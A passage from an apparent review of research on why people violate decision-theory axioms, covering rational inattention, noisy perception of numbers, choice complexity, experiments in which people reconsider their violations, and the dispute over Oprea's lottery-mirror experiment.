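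Then a supplier offers him ice cream. Selling it every day would earn $250 on average, but someone who knew the weather could earn $400, so studying the forecast is now well worth it. On days when he expects rain, he doesn't want ice cream, and umbrellas are better than bread. The probability that he stocks umbrellas rises from zero to about 25%.

No random utility model can produce this result. In such a model the agent draws a utility function at random and chooses the option it ranks highest, so adding ice cream to the menu cannot make an umbrella the best option if it wasn't already. The shopkeeper violates regularity even though his goals never change and he makes the best possible use of costly information. Better resources would remove the violation, since with free forecasts he would sell umbrellas whenever it rained, with or without ice cream on the menu.

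The theory also accounts for the commuter with the red and blue buses, because the agent treats options as one when she knows they are equally good. But it explains some obvious mistakes less well, because the agent never chooses an option that she knows is worse than another in every state. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) extends the theory by adding a pull towards common characteristics, so that a buyer finds bad cars harder to avoid when most cars are bad.

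### Imprecise numbers

People can read "$20" correctly and still have only a rough sense of how much it is. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, use this imprecision to explain why people turn down small gambles that are better than fair. Expected utility theory normally explains risk aversion by the declining value of extra wealth, but a few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, under this explanation, someone who would turn down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at any level of wealth would, implausibly, also turn down a coin toss that risked $1,000 for any prize, however large.

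Khaw and colleagues start from research on how people judge the number of dots in a picture without counting. The difference that people can detect grows in proportion to the number of dots, so telling 10 from 12 is about as hard as telling 100 from 120. This is what would happen if the brain recorded a number n as

r = ln n + noise,

where the noise has the same standard deviation ν for every number. There is evidence that people also use this rough sense of size when they see written numerals. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to confuse $20 with $22 in a straight choice, but they think that people judge gambles partly by intuition.

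An agent who knows that her impressions are noisy should adjust them towards what is typical. If the logarithms of the amounts she encounters have a standard deviation of σ, her best estimate shrinks differences between logarithms by a factor

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²),

which is less than 1. Suppose she can have an amount C for certain or a chance p of a larger amount X. She underestimates how much larger X is, so she asks for a larger prize than she would if she saw both numbers exactly. She takes the gamble half the time when

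X / C = (1/p)^(1/β),

whereas for a fair gamble X / C would be 1/p.

In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they would pay five cents for a 50% chance of some larger prize. A 10-cent prize would make the bet fair, but one participant was indifferent at about 10.7 cents. Khaw and colleagues fit this person's choices with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, which makes β about 0.93 and the predicted point of indifference about 10.5 cents. The agent in their model requires the same percentage premium when she stakes 5 cents as when she stakes 50 dollars, so the model avoids Rabin's problem. She requires this premium even though she only wants to maximize her expected wealth and does not dislike risk.

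The same shrinkage produces a framing effect that Kahneman and Tversky reported. People imagine they have received $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. Most take the certain $500. Others imagine they have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble, although both problems offer the same choice between a total of $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. An agent who underestimates how much larger $1,000 is than $500 will undervalue the risky gain and so avoid it, but will also underestimate the risky loss and so accept it.

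Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices between a certain amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. The certain amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40. According to the model, only the ratio of the two amounts should matter. Statistical comparisons favoured this prediction over a more flexible model for 19 of the 20 students. However, the students took the gamble less often than predicted when the amounts were largest. In an earlier experiment with real prizes of up to hundreds of dollars, Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. Khaw and colleagues suggest that at such stakes the declining value of additional wealth may start to matter too.

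A more distinctive prediction is that people with a noisier sense of number should choose more randomly and be more risk-averse, whereas standard models treat these as separate traits. The two were correlated in the Columbia data. Garcia and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots chose more randomly between gambles and were more risk-averse. This is good evidence that an imprecise sense of number explains part of what looks like a preference for safety, though a correlation between people cannot show how large a part.

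So far the agent has perceived probabilities exactly. Such an agent cannot show the common ratio effect, because cutting both chances of winning in the same proportion doesn't change which product of chance and estimated prize is larger. Khaw and colleagues therefore let the agent perceive probabilities imprecisely as well, which pulls her estimates of them away from 0 and 1. Under simplifying assumptions, she treats a probability p as

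w(p) = ap^b / (ap^b + (1 − p)^b),

where a is positive and b is between 0 and 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.7, she treats 80% as about 73%, 25% as 32% and 20% as 27%. An 80% chance of 4,000 then seems to be worth about 2,900, less than a certain 3,000. But a 20% chance of 4,000 seems to be worth about 1,100, more than the 950 for a 25% chance of 3,000. She makes the same switch as the people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, and violates independence, because she misjudges the odds.

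### Telling the models apart

The table shows what each model predicts when experimenters make a single change, either adding a decoy that is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A, or multiplying every payoff by ten.

| Model | Effect of the decoy | Effect of larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization | More mistakes, but no special advantage for B | Slightly fewer mistakes |
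| Noisy calculation with comparisons | B gains | Fewer reversals, if the noise stays the same |
| Rational inattention | None, if the agent already knows that the decoy is worse than B | Far fewer mistakes |
| Imprecise coding of amounts | B cannot gain | None |

Simple normalization cannot produce the attraction effect because the divisor depends only on the total value of the options. A decoy worth 4 has the same effect whether it resembles A or B. (Models that rescale each feature separately can produce the attraction effect.) Imprecise coding of amounts cannot produce it either if the agent codes each amount independently. Wedell's results therefore favour the account of Howes and colleagues. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) provide further support in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*, where they found that the effect weakens when one option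 is worth clearly more than the other. Someone who can already tell which option is better learns little from a decoy. Hao and Lewis (2024) add that people rank the features of options differently, which partly explains why some show the effect more than others.

The other models' predictions differ more sharply when payoffs grow. Suppose someone chooses the better of two options 92% of the time, and the values are then multiplied by ten. Normalization, with the numbers in the example, predicts that she will choose correctly only 94% of the time. Rational inattention predicts that she will almost never make a mistake if the options look alike beforehand, because close attention is now worthwhile. The Columbia students' choices hardly changed when the amounts grew more than fivefold, which fits the imprecise coding of numbers best. But the students saw large and small amounts in random order,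 so they could not have known how much attention a choice deserved before reading it. A version of rational inattention with a fixed amount of attention would also predict no change.

A single set of choices often cannot distinguish rational inattention from random utility. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that when prior beliefs are fixed, rational inattention with a suitable cost of information can match any of a broad class of random utility models. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change people's prior beliefs, for example by telling the shopkeeper that rain has become more likely.

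Simple normalization and the imprecise coding of amounts both imply strong stochastic transitivity in choices between pairs. Neither can explain the violations that Mellers and colleagues found in choices between gambles, let alone the cycles that Tversky looked for. To explain these, a model must assume that the agent compares options feature by feature, or that her noise depends on which two options she is comparing.

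## Experiments that vary complexity, ability and reflection

If people violate the axioms because of their limited resources, violations should be more common in complex choices than in simple ones. They should also be rarer among people with more cognitive ability and when people pay closer attention or reconsider their choices. But if people violate the axioms because they care about things such as regret or fairness, further thought need not remove the violations and might even add to them.

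### Measuring how hard a choice is

Relating violations to complexity requires a measure of complexity. Error rates can provide one if the task has a right answer, but an experimenter cannot tell whether an ordinary choice between two lotteries was an error without knowing the person's utility function. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) therefore paid participants a fixed bonus for correctly saying which lottery in a pair had the higher expected value. From the errors in 2,220 problems, Enke and Shubatt estimated which features make lotteries hard to compare, and combined those features into an index that predicts the error rate for any pair.

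People made more errors when the expected values were close, when the lotteries had many possible outcomes, and when the payouts were large or included losses. The most important feature by far was what Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity. It is the average gap between the two lotteries' outcomes, when each lottery's outcomes are lined up from worst to best, minus the difference in expected value.

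| Choice | Difference in expected value | Average gap | Excess dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 for certain, or an even chance of $9 or $11 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| $9 for certain, or an even chance of $6 or $14 | $1 | $4 | $3 |
| $9 for certain, or an even chance of $0 or $20 | $1 | $10 | $9 |

In the first choice, the lottery never pays less than the certain amount, so there is no trade-off. In the third, it pays $9 less half the time and $11 more the other half, so a person has to weigh these large differences against each other to find the lottery's small average advantage.

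An index built from errors about expected value might not apply to ordinary choices, because people may have good reasons to prefer the lottery with the lower expected value. Enke and Shubatt assume only that whatever makes expected values hard to compare also makes it hard to work out which lottery one prefers. In support, they found that people making ordinary choices were less sure they had chosen well when the index was higher.

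They then applied the index to about one million decisions in 11,000 problems. The index had a correlation of 0.56 with how often people gave different answers to the same problem, so it accounts for about 31% of the variation between problems. From the least to the most complex problems, people reversed their answers more often and chose the lottery with the lower expected value more often, with both rates rising by 35 to 39 percentage points. The rise in reversals is very large, since someone who tossed a coin every time would reverse only half of her answers.

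Reversing an answer does not in itself violate transitivity or independence, but such noise can make a person with transitive preferences produce occasional cycles. The noise is much stronger for some pairs of options than for others. Standard models of random choice assume that people waver mainly when two options are nearly equal in value. Enke and Shubatt measured closeness in value with prospect theory and found that their index explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in reversals and other signs of error as closeness did.

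Uneven noise can also look like a taste. Suppose a person who cares only about expected value can have either $8 for certain or a lottery worth $10 on average. If the lottery is simple, she might choose it 95% of the time. If its outcomes are far apart, she might choose it only 65% of the time, and an observer would conclude that she dislikes risk. Replace the $8 with $12, and the same noise makes her choose the lottery too often, as if she enjoyed risk. (Economists also try to separate complexity from attitudes to risk with deterministic mirrors, which are payments described like lotteries that pay the lottery's expected value for certain.)

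*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) extends the idea beyond lotteries. In its model, two phone plans are easy to compare if one is cheaper in every respect, and hard to compare if one has a lower monthly fee and the other has cheaper data. Shubatt and Yang tested the model on choices between lotteries, between payments at different dates, and between goods with several features whose values the experimenters had fixed. People were 15 percentage points more likely to reverse their answers in the problems with the hardest tradeoffs than in those with the easiest.

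Shubatt and Yang also manipulated the difficulty of comparisons to see whether a well-known inconsistency, preference reversal, would disappear. People who choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90 often put a higher price on the second lottery. If someone prices the first at $9 and the second at $12, her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the first lottery to the second, which is worth $12 to her, and prefers $12 to $9, which is what the first lottery is worth to her. According to Shubatt and Yang, long shots are hard to compare with guaranteed amounts of money, so people's valuations drift towards the middle of the range of prices on offer. When participants valued lotteries in chances of winning a prize instead of in money, the overall pattern of reversals disappeared. This tests the explanation more directly than a correlation would, because the lotteries stayed the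 same and only the comparisons changed.

### Differences between people

Pooling the answers of many people, like complexity, can make some choices look noisier than others. Researchers often pool answers because they rarely have enough from each person to estimate individual choice probabilities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on snacks, in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% favoured KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. A researcher looking at the pooled answers could be misled into concluding that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit.

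But a population whose members never waver could produce the same figures:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

This is the argument of Regenwetter and colleagues, applied to differences between people instead of one person's changes from day to day, and it has the same limits. No mixture of people who each satisfy strong stochastic transitivity could produce figures of 90%, 90% and 60%, but a single person who finds the last pair hard to compare could.

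Si built a statistical test around this difference and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the violations better than difficulty of comparison did. Differences between people accounted for more of the real data, even though they could account for less of the data that Si generated at random.

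Neither experiment involved lotteries, and differences between people cannot explain why the same person gives two different answers to the same question. Si's objection therefore does not undermine Enke and Shubatt's most important result. The objection is stronger against their finding that people choose the lottery with the lower expected value more often in complex problems. When two lotteries are very different, cautious and adventurous people have more reason to disagree about them, even if nobody makes a mistake. Shubatt and Yang report that such differences between people cannot fully explain the effect of difficult tradeoffs in their data.

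### Age, ability and attention

Children have less memory and less practice at reasoning than adults. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) therefore compared pupils from two grades of public schools in Oregon with university students. Each participant received 11 lists of three to seven bundles and circled a favourite on each. The bundles were made up of bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice, and participants took home the bundle they circled on one of the lists. Because the bundles were already listed, the children did not have to do arithmetic to stay within a budget.

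| Group | Number | Average violations of GARP, out of 11 | Share with no violations | Afriat's efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choices | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The number of violations halves between the ages of 7 and 11, as the hypothesis of limited resources predicts, but then hardly changes. The efficiency index, a version of the CCEI, is nearly the same for all three groups, so the youngest children's violations were more frequent but not much more severe. Among 37 sixth graders who had taken a mathematics test, those with better scores had slightly fewer violations, but the link was not statistically significant and the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

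Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might have separated 11-year-olds from adults. Some evidence suggests that ability matters more in harder problems. Isabelle Brocas and colleagues reported in 2019 that people with better working memory and higher IQ scores were more consistent with GARP when they chose between bundles of three goods, but not when the bundles contained only two (recounted in Gill and Qiao's *Choosing Complexity*, 2026). We would expect this if almost everyone can handle two goods. Consistency is also positively correlated with household wealth, but people who differ in IQ or wealth differ in many other ways too, so these correlations cannot establish the cause.

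Comparisons between GARP experiments are even less reliable. Harbaugh and colleagues cite two such experiments. In Reinhard Sippel's, 24 of 42 students violated GARP when they chose among eight goods. In James Andreoni and John Miller's, only 9% of 142 students violated it when they divided money between themselves and another person. Dividing money is simpler, but the two tests also used different budgets, so they were not equally likely to detect an inconsistent person.

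People who are good at following complicated procedures are not always good at judging when to use them. Gill and Qiao asked 307 students at Purdue University to choose between a simpler task and a more complex one that paid more for success. Both tasks involved following the rules of a small automaton, like the ones in Salant's theory. Students with higher scores on a reasoning test made fewer mistakes on the tasks and chose the complex one more often. The researchers estimated that in about 75% of cases students chose the task that would earn them more on average, and that in all the other cases they chose a task that was too complex for them. Higher reasoning scores were only weakly associated with choosing well.

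A person's attention varies in a way that their IQ does not, and *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention* (Chung, Doren and colleagues, 2025) links greater attention to more rational choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave the same pairs of lotteries to students in a laboratory and to people online, who tend to pay less attention. The online participants violated independence at 42% of opportunities and the students at 35%. This also suggests that attention matters, but the comparison is rougher because the two groups may have differed in other respects. Even the students violated the axiom often.

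### Arguing for independence

Leonard Savage once broke his own sure-thing principle. The economist Maurice Allais had devised two choices:

- $500,000 for certain (A), or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (B)
- an 11% chance of $500,000 (C), or a 10% chance of $2.5 million (D).

Savage preferred A to B and D to C. He then imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

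| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so Savage thought they should not affect his preferences. Without them, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. He switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

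In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would also change their minds. They gave participants explicit arguments for the principle, but the violations persisted. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the test in 2024 using Savage's own arguments and got the same result.

Someone who rejects Savage's argument may have understood it. If she would regret giving up a certain fortune, winning nothing under B is worse for her than winning nothing under D, as in the redescription of the common ratio effect. The argument then fails because she distinguishes outcomes that Savage treats as the same. But people who find the table confusing would also fail to change their minds, so the persistence of the violations does not show which explanation is right.

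### Choosing an axiom and then breaking it

Earlier researchers had also invited people to reconsider their violations, but Bayle and colleagues note that these studies used small samples, offered little or no payment for careful answers, and often guided the discussion. Nielsen and Rehbeck designed an experiment without these weaknesses. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules illustrated with coloured circles, each representing an unknown lottery. For each rule, participants could either let it determine a choice or make the choice themselves. For example, someone who picked the transitivity rule, and later preferred A to B and B to C, would automatically receive A in the choice between A and C.

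Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity, independence and IIA. Another six were their opposites, such as a rule that selects C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants picked the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. If they were picking rules to please the experimenters or to avoid the trouble of choosing, they should have picked the opposites more often.

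Nielsen and Rehbeck then asked the participants 33 lottery questions chosen to provoke violations. Picking an axiom did not help people obey it. Those who had picked an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the computer showed each participant every conflict between her choices and a rule she had picked. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and any of her answers could determine her payment. Participants resolved 47% of the 468 conflicts with the axioms by changing their choices to fit the axiom, and 13% by dropping the axiom. They left 37% as they were and made some other change in the remaining 3%.

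These averages hide large differences between axioms. The table shows how often people changed their choices to fit a rule they had picked and then broken.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency (the same answer to the same question) | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
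| Branch independence (replacing a part shared by two lotteries does not change the preference) | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Independence, online experiment | 31% of 471 | 31% of 216 |
| Dominance (a lottery with better chances of more money is preferred) | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for multiple answers from the same person. For IIA and transitivity, but not for the other axioms, people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for IIA, though the effect was smaller.

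The lack of a significant difference for consistency and branch independence means little, because there were only seven or eight conflicts with the opposite rules. The evidence on independence is much stronger. The online experiment had 500 participants and produced 687 conflicts, and people were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. This agrees with Slovic and Tversky's finding.

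This is still not enough evidence to conclude that people reject independence. Few people would knowingly turn down better chances of more money, and 90% of participants picked the dominance rule. Yet 85% of those who picked it violated it at least once, and they left 49% of these conflicts unresolved. They are unlikely to have had a considered preference for the worse lottery. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, limited understanding can both cause violations and keep people from correcting them.

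Fatigue may also leave some conflicts unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran another version of the experiment in which participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. These participants picked more rules, so they had more conflicts to consider, and they left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

### Reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to make the axioms easier to understand. They split independence into six simpler principles. According to one of these, a coin toss that leads to a second coin toss for a prize is as good as a 25% chance of the prize. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments, and described the same options in more than one way. When a student's choices conflicted, they showed them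 together on a computer and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both questions or differently. The student could then change one choice, both or neither.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. Between their first choices and the end of the second session, their inconsistent choices between descriptions fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible cases, and their violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the random variation in the students' choices fell by 70%, while their average willingness to take risks showed no systematic change. This looks more like a reduction in errors than a change in tastes, although the estimate assumes that the students' underlying preferences satisfy expected utility theory.

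The researchers also showed students pairs of choices that were already consistent, to check whether they would change any answer they were asked about. The students revised only 1.9% of these pairs, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they were not just changing answers at random. But a student who wanted to look consistent would do the same, and because the choices were hypothetical, changing them had no consequences.

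### Correcting a mistake or looking consistent

People sometimes sacrifice what they want to look rational. Harbaugh and colleagues first planned to compare the children with economics professors and graduate students. These participants knew about revealed preference, and said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred. Most had taken as much as possible of one good because they knew this would satisfy GARP. The researchers had to recruit undergraduates who had not yet studied the theory instead.

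*When Choices Are Mistakes* gives participants less reason to behave like this, since they can resolve a conflict just as easily by dropping the rule. The opposite rules also roughly measure how readily people change their choices to fit any rule they have picked. People who pick such odd rules may be unusual, but Nielsen and Rehbeck found a similar gap among those who had picked both an axiom and its opposite. These participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19%. A general wish to follow rules therefore explains only a small part of the revisions for transitivity and IIA, though it could explain most or all of them for independence.

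Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment does not support the idea that more reflective people are keener on independence, even though such people should be better at spotting a real mistake. Participants answered ten puzzles designed to measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before accepting it. When participants with below-average scores violated independence, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. People who sided with the axiom took 28 seconds to answer on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick answer may reflect a strong preference for following the axiom, but it could equally come from deferring to the rule without much thought.

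Some participants may have revised their choices to break a near-tie, rather than to correct a mistake or look good. One wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rules were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that she or he had switched them all. Someone who is almost indifferent between two lotteries can use an axiom to decide, and she loses little whichever she picks. Her revision shows that the original choice did not express a firm preference, but it does not show that the choice was a serious mistake.

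Any such experiment also influences the people it studies. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that teaching people axioms and confronting them with arguments both involve some "education" or "preaching". Even a neutral screen that shows two choices side by side describes the problem in a new way, so it can introduce framing effects, which such experiments are partly meant to remove. People have more information when they revise a choice than when they first made it, which is a reason to trust the revised choice more, but experimenters cannot show people their choices without describing them in some way.

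The best evidence that people do not simply agree to whatever looks consistent comes from the one principle that the Cornell students kept violating, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. It says that a choice should not depend on things that might have happened but did not. Violations did not decline over either session, although the students had the same opportunities to revise their choices as with the other principles, and presumably the same wish to please. They seem to have thought that what might have happened was a good reason to choose differently.

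## The dispute over whether complexity explains anomalies in risky choice

Researchers can test whether inconsistent choices are mistakes by asking people to reconsider them. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) instead took the risk out of lotteries and kept the rest of the problem the same. If people's odd behaviour came from their feelings about risk, it should have disappeared. Most of it remained, and economists have argued about the reason since.

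### Two patterns in the prices of lotteries

Experimenters who ask people what a lottery is worth have repeatedly found what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern:

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | People value it at more than the average win of $2.50 | People value it at less than the average win of $22.50 |
| Losing $25 | People would pay more than $2.50 to avoid it | People would pay less than $22.50 to avoid it |

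People seem to seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to avoid it otherwise. They also tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, a pattern called loss aversion. For example, someone who would risk losing $10 on a coin toss only if she could win at least $18 gives losses 1.8 times the weight of gains.

Prospect theory explains the fourfold pattern by probability weighting, which means that people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. A suitably curved utility function could produce the same prices for a single prize, but the pattern recurs with prizes of very different sizes, and no single utility function can fit all of them.

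Probability weighting conflicts with independence because reducing two probabilities by the same proportion does not reduce their weights equally in proportion. It can therefore produce the common ratio effect, as misperceived odds did in the model of Khaw and colleagues. Loss aversion makes choices depend on whether someone describes an outcome as a gain or a loss, but it does not violate independence by itself.

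### Boxes of money

Oprea described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes each hold $25 and ten hold nothing. Under the lottery rule, a computer opens one box at random and pays the participant what is inside. Under the mirror rule, it opens all the boxes and pays the average, which is $22.50 for certain. This deterministic mirror looks the same as the lottery and requires much the same thinking, but its value does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

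He measured how much a participant valued a set of boxes by showing her a list of choices between the boxes and a sure amount of money, which rose by $1 with each row. The row where she switched from the boxes to the money showed how much she valued the boxes. To measure loss aversion, he put −$10 or −$15 in half of the boxes and raised the amount in the other half until she preferred the boxes to receiving nothing. A mirror with 50 boxes of −$10 and 50 boxes of $14 pays $2 for certain, so anyone who turns it down gives up $2.

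In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries in one half and their 12 mirrors in the other, with the halves in random order. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly for lotteries also tended to show them strongly for mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came only from attitudes to risk, people should have shown them for lotteries but not for mirrors, but only 14% did.

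Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes, which people make because lotteries are complex. He means that working out what a lottery is worth takes effort, even for someone with settled tastes. The results barely changed when he used four boxes instead of 100, so hard arithmetic does not seem to be the main cause. He suspects that people decide at the outset whether to value the boxes carefully or guess roughly. Several existing models of rough guessing, including those in which people code numbers imprecisely, apply to mirrors as well as lotteries.

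Some of his further results support this account. People who answered quickly, gave different prices for the same boxes or did badly on reflection puzzles showed the patterns more strongly, for both lotteries and mirrors. When he replaced the list of choices with another standard way of eliciting prices, the prices changed about four times as much as they did when he removed the risk. Prices based on stable tastes should not depend so much on how an experimenter elicits them. But when he tested 113 undergraduates with five times the stakes, the patterns were weaker in mirrors than in lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 82% as strong, and loss aversion only 54% as strong.

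### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and reached a very different conclusion. According to Simonsohn's account on the blog Data Colada, the experiment confused many of its participants. Before each half of the experiment, participants had to answer four multiple-choice questions about the upcoming task, which involved either lotteries or mirrors, and try again whenever they were wrong. Three quarters of them made at least one error. Among the quarter who made none, the median price of a mirror was its true value, while the median price of a lottery followed prospect theory.

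The confusion also showed in the prices. About 21% of participants gave an incoherent set of prices, for example by valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments on prospect theory. Even participants who made no errors on the questions were incoherent 12.4% of the time, a higher rate than in the full sample of any of those earlier experiments.

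Confusion could make mirrors resemble lotteries in two ways. Some people may have thought that a mirror was a lottery and priced it according to their real attitude to risk. Others may have answered carelessly. Someone who picks a random row on a list of prices from $0 to $25 will answer $12.50 on average. That is far too much for boxes worth $2.50 and far too little for boxes worth $22.50, so she appears to overweight small chances and underweight large ones. She would do this for lotteries and mirrors alike, so a mixture of careful and careless people would also produce the correlation between the two tasks.

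A direct choice between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25 avoids this problem, because careless answers push the results towards an even split instead of towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Using such choices, Wu found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries, but not in mirrors. Only half of the participants took the 10% lottery, however, so his results did not fully support prospect theory either. Ferdinand Vieider also used direct choices, but reported that people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically. Direct choices do not settle the dispute until someone explains why the two experiments produced different results.

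### Means, medians and effort

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics made two changes at once, dropping everyone who had made an error and replacing the mean he had used with the median. When he drops the same people but keeps the mean, both patterns still appear in the mirrors, and the deviation from the true value is statistically significant in every task.

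The median and the mean can both be right. Suppose six people price a mirror at its true value of $2.50 and four price it at $8. The median is $2.50, the same as if nobody had made a mistake, but the mean is $4.70. The critics' median shows that the typical careful participant worked out what the mirror paid, while the mean shows that the other participants' errors did not cancel out. According to Oprea, about three quarters of the deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts, whether or not he excluded the people who had made errors.

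However, the direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. When a set of boxes is worth $2.50 and the list of prices runs from $0 to $25, there is much more room to overvalue the boxes than to undervalue them. Almost any kind of inattention would therefore produce errors in that direction.

Oprea also denies that the comprehension questions measured confusion. He wrote them to teach participants the rules, gave no reward for answering correctly the first time, and corrected wrong answers. The share of participants who made an error fell by more than half over the course of the mirror questions. Fewer than half of the errors on these questions were consistent with mistaking a mirror for a lottery. Participants who made more errors also showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries, where that mistake could not have affected their prices. He thinks the errors mostly identify participants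 who made little effort.

This reply is convincing against the claim that three quarters of the participants mistook mirrors for lotteries. It is less convincing against the charge of carelessness, which Oprea accepts in *Reply to Data Colada*. He writes that he built the mirrors to measure exactly what the critics call measurement error. If people save effort by naming a price near the middle of the list, they are using a cognitive shortcut that will distort the prices of lotteries too.

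Both sides accept that careless answers can produce the patterns that prospect theory predicts, and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to this problem. They disagree about how often it happened in earlier experiments. Data Colada argues that an unusually confusing experiment cannot reveal how many people answered carelessly in clearer ones. The high rate of incoherent prices supports this point, which Oprea addressed least in his first reply. He postponed a full answer, but noted that few of Vieider's participants gave incoherent answers and that the results were still similar.

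### Subtracting the mistakes

The critics also suggest separating mistakes from tastes by subtracting each person's errors about mirrors from her deviations on lotteries. Suppose someone prices a 10% chance of $25 at $6 and its mirror at $5. She overvalues the lottery by $3.50 and the mirror by $2.50, so a taste for long shots could explain only $1 of the $3.50.

Oprea points out that the remainder is small compared with the original patterns, even for the participants who seem most careful. On this calculation, most of what experimenters have measured with lists of prices is error. But this conclusion depends on the calculation's assumptions. If the woman in the example took the mirror for a lottery, her price of $5 already reflects her taste for long shots, and subtracting it removes the taste the calculation is meant to measure. Lotteries may also be harder to value than mirrors, in which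 case part of the remaining dollar is a mistake too. Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found in 2019 that people overbid for an object 20 percentage points less often when its value was certain than when it was uncertain, though the right bid was the same.

### Is a mistaken preference still a preference?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the two patterns when there is no risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational. In 1979 they wrote that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also didn't think the patterns were limited to risk. They derived them from general facts about perception, such as that people notice changes in temperature more than its absolute level,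 and partly from evidence about riskless gains and losses.

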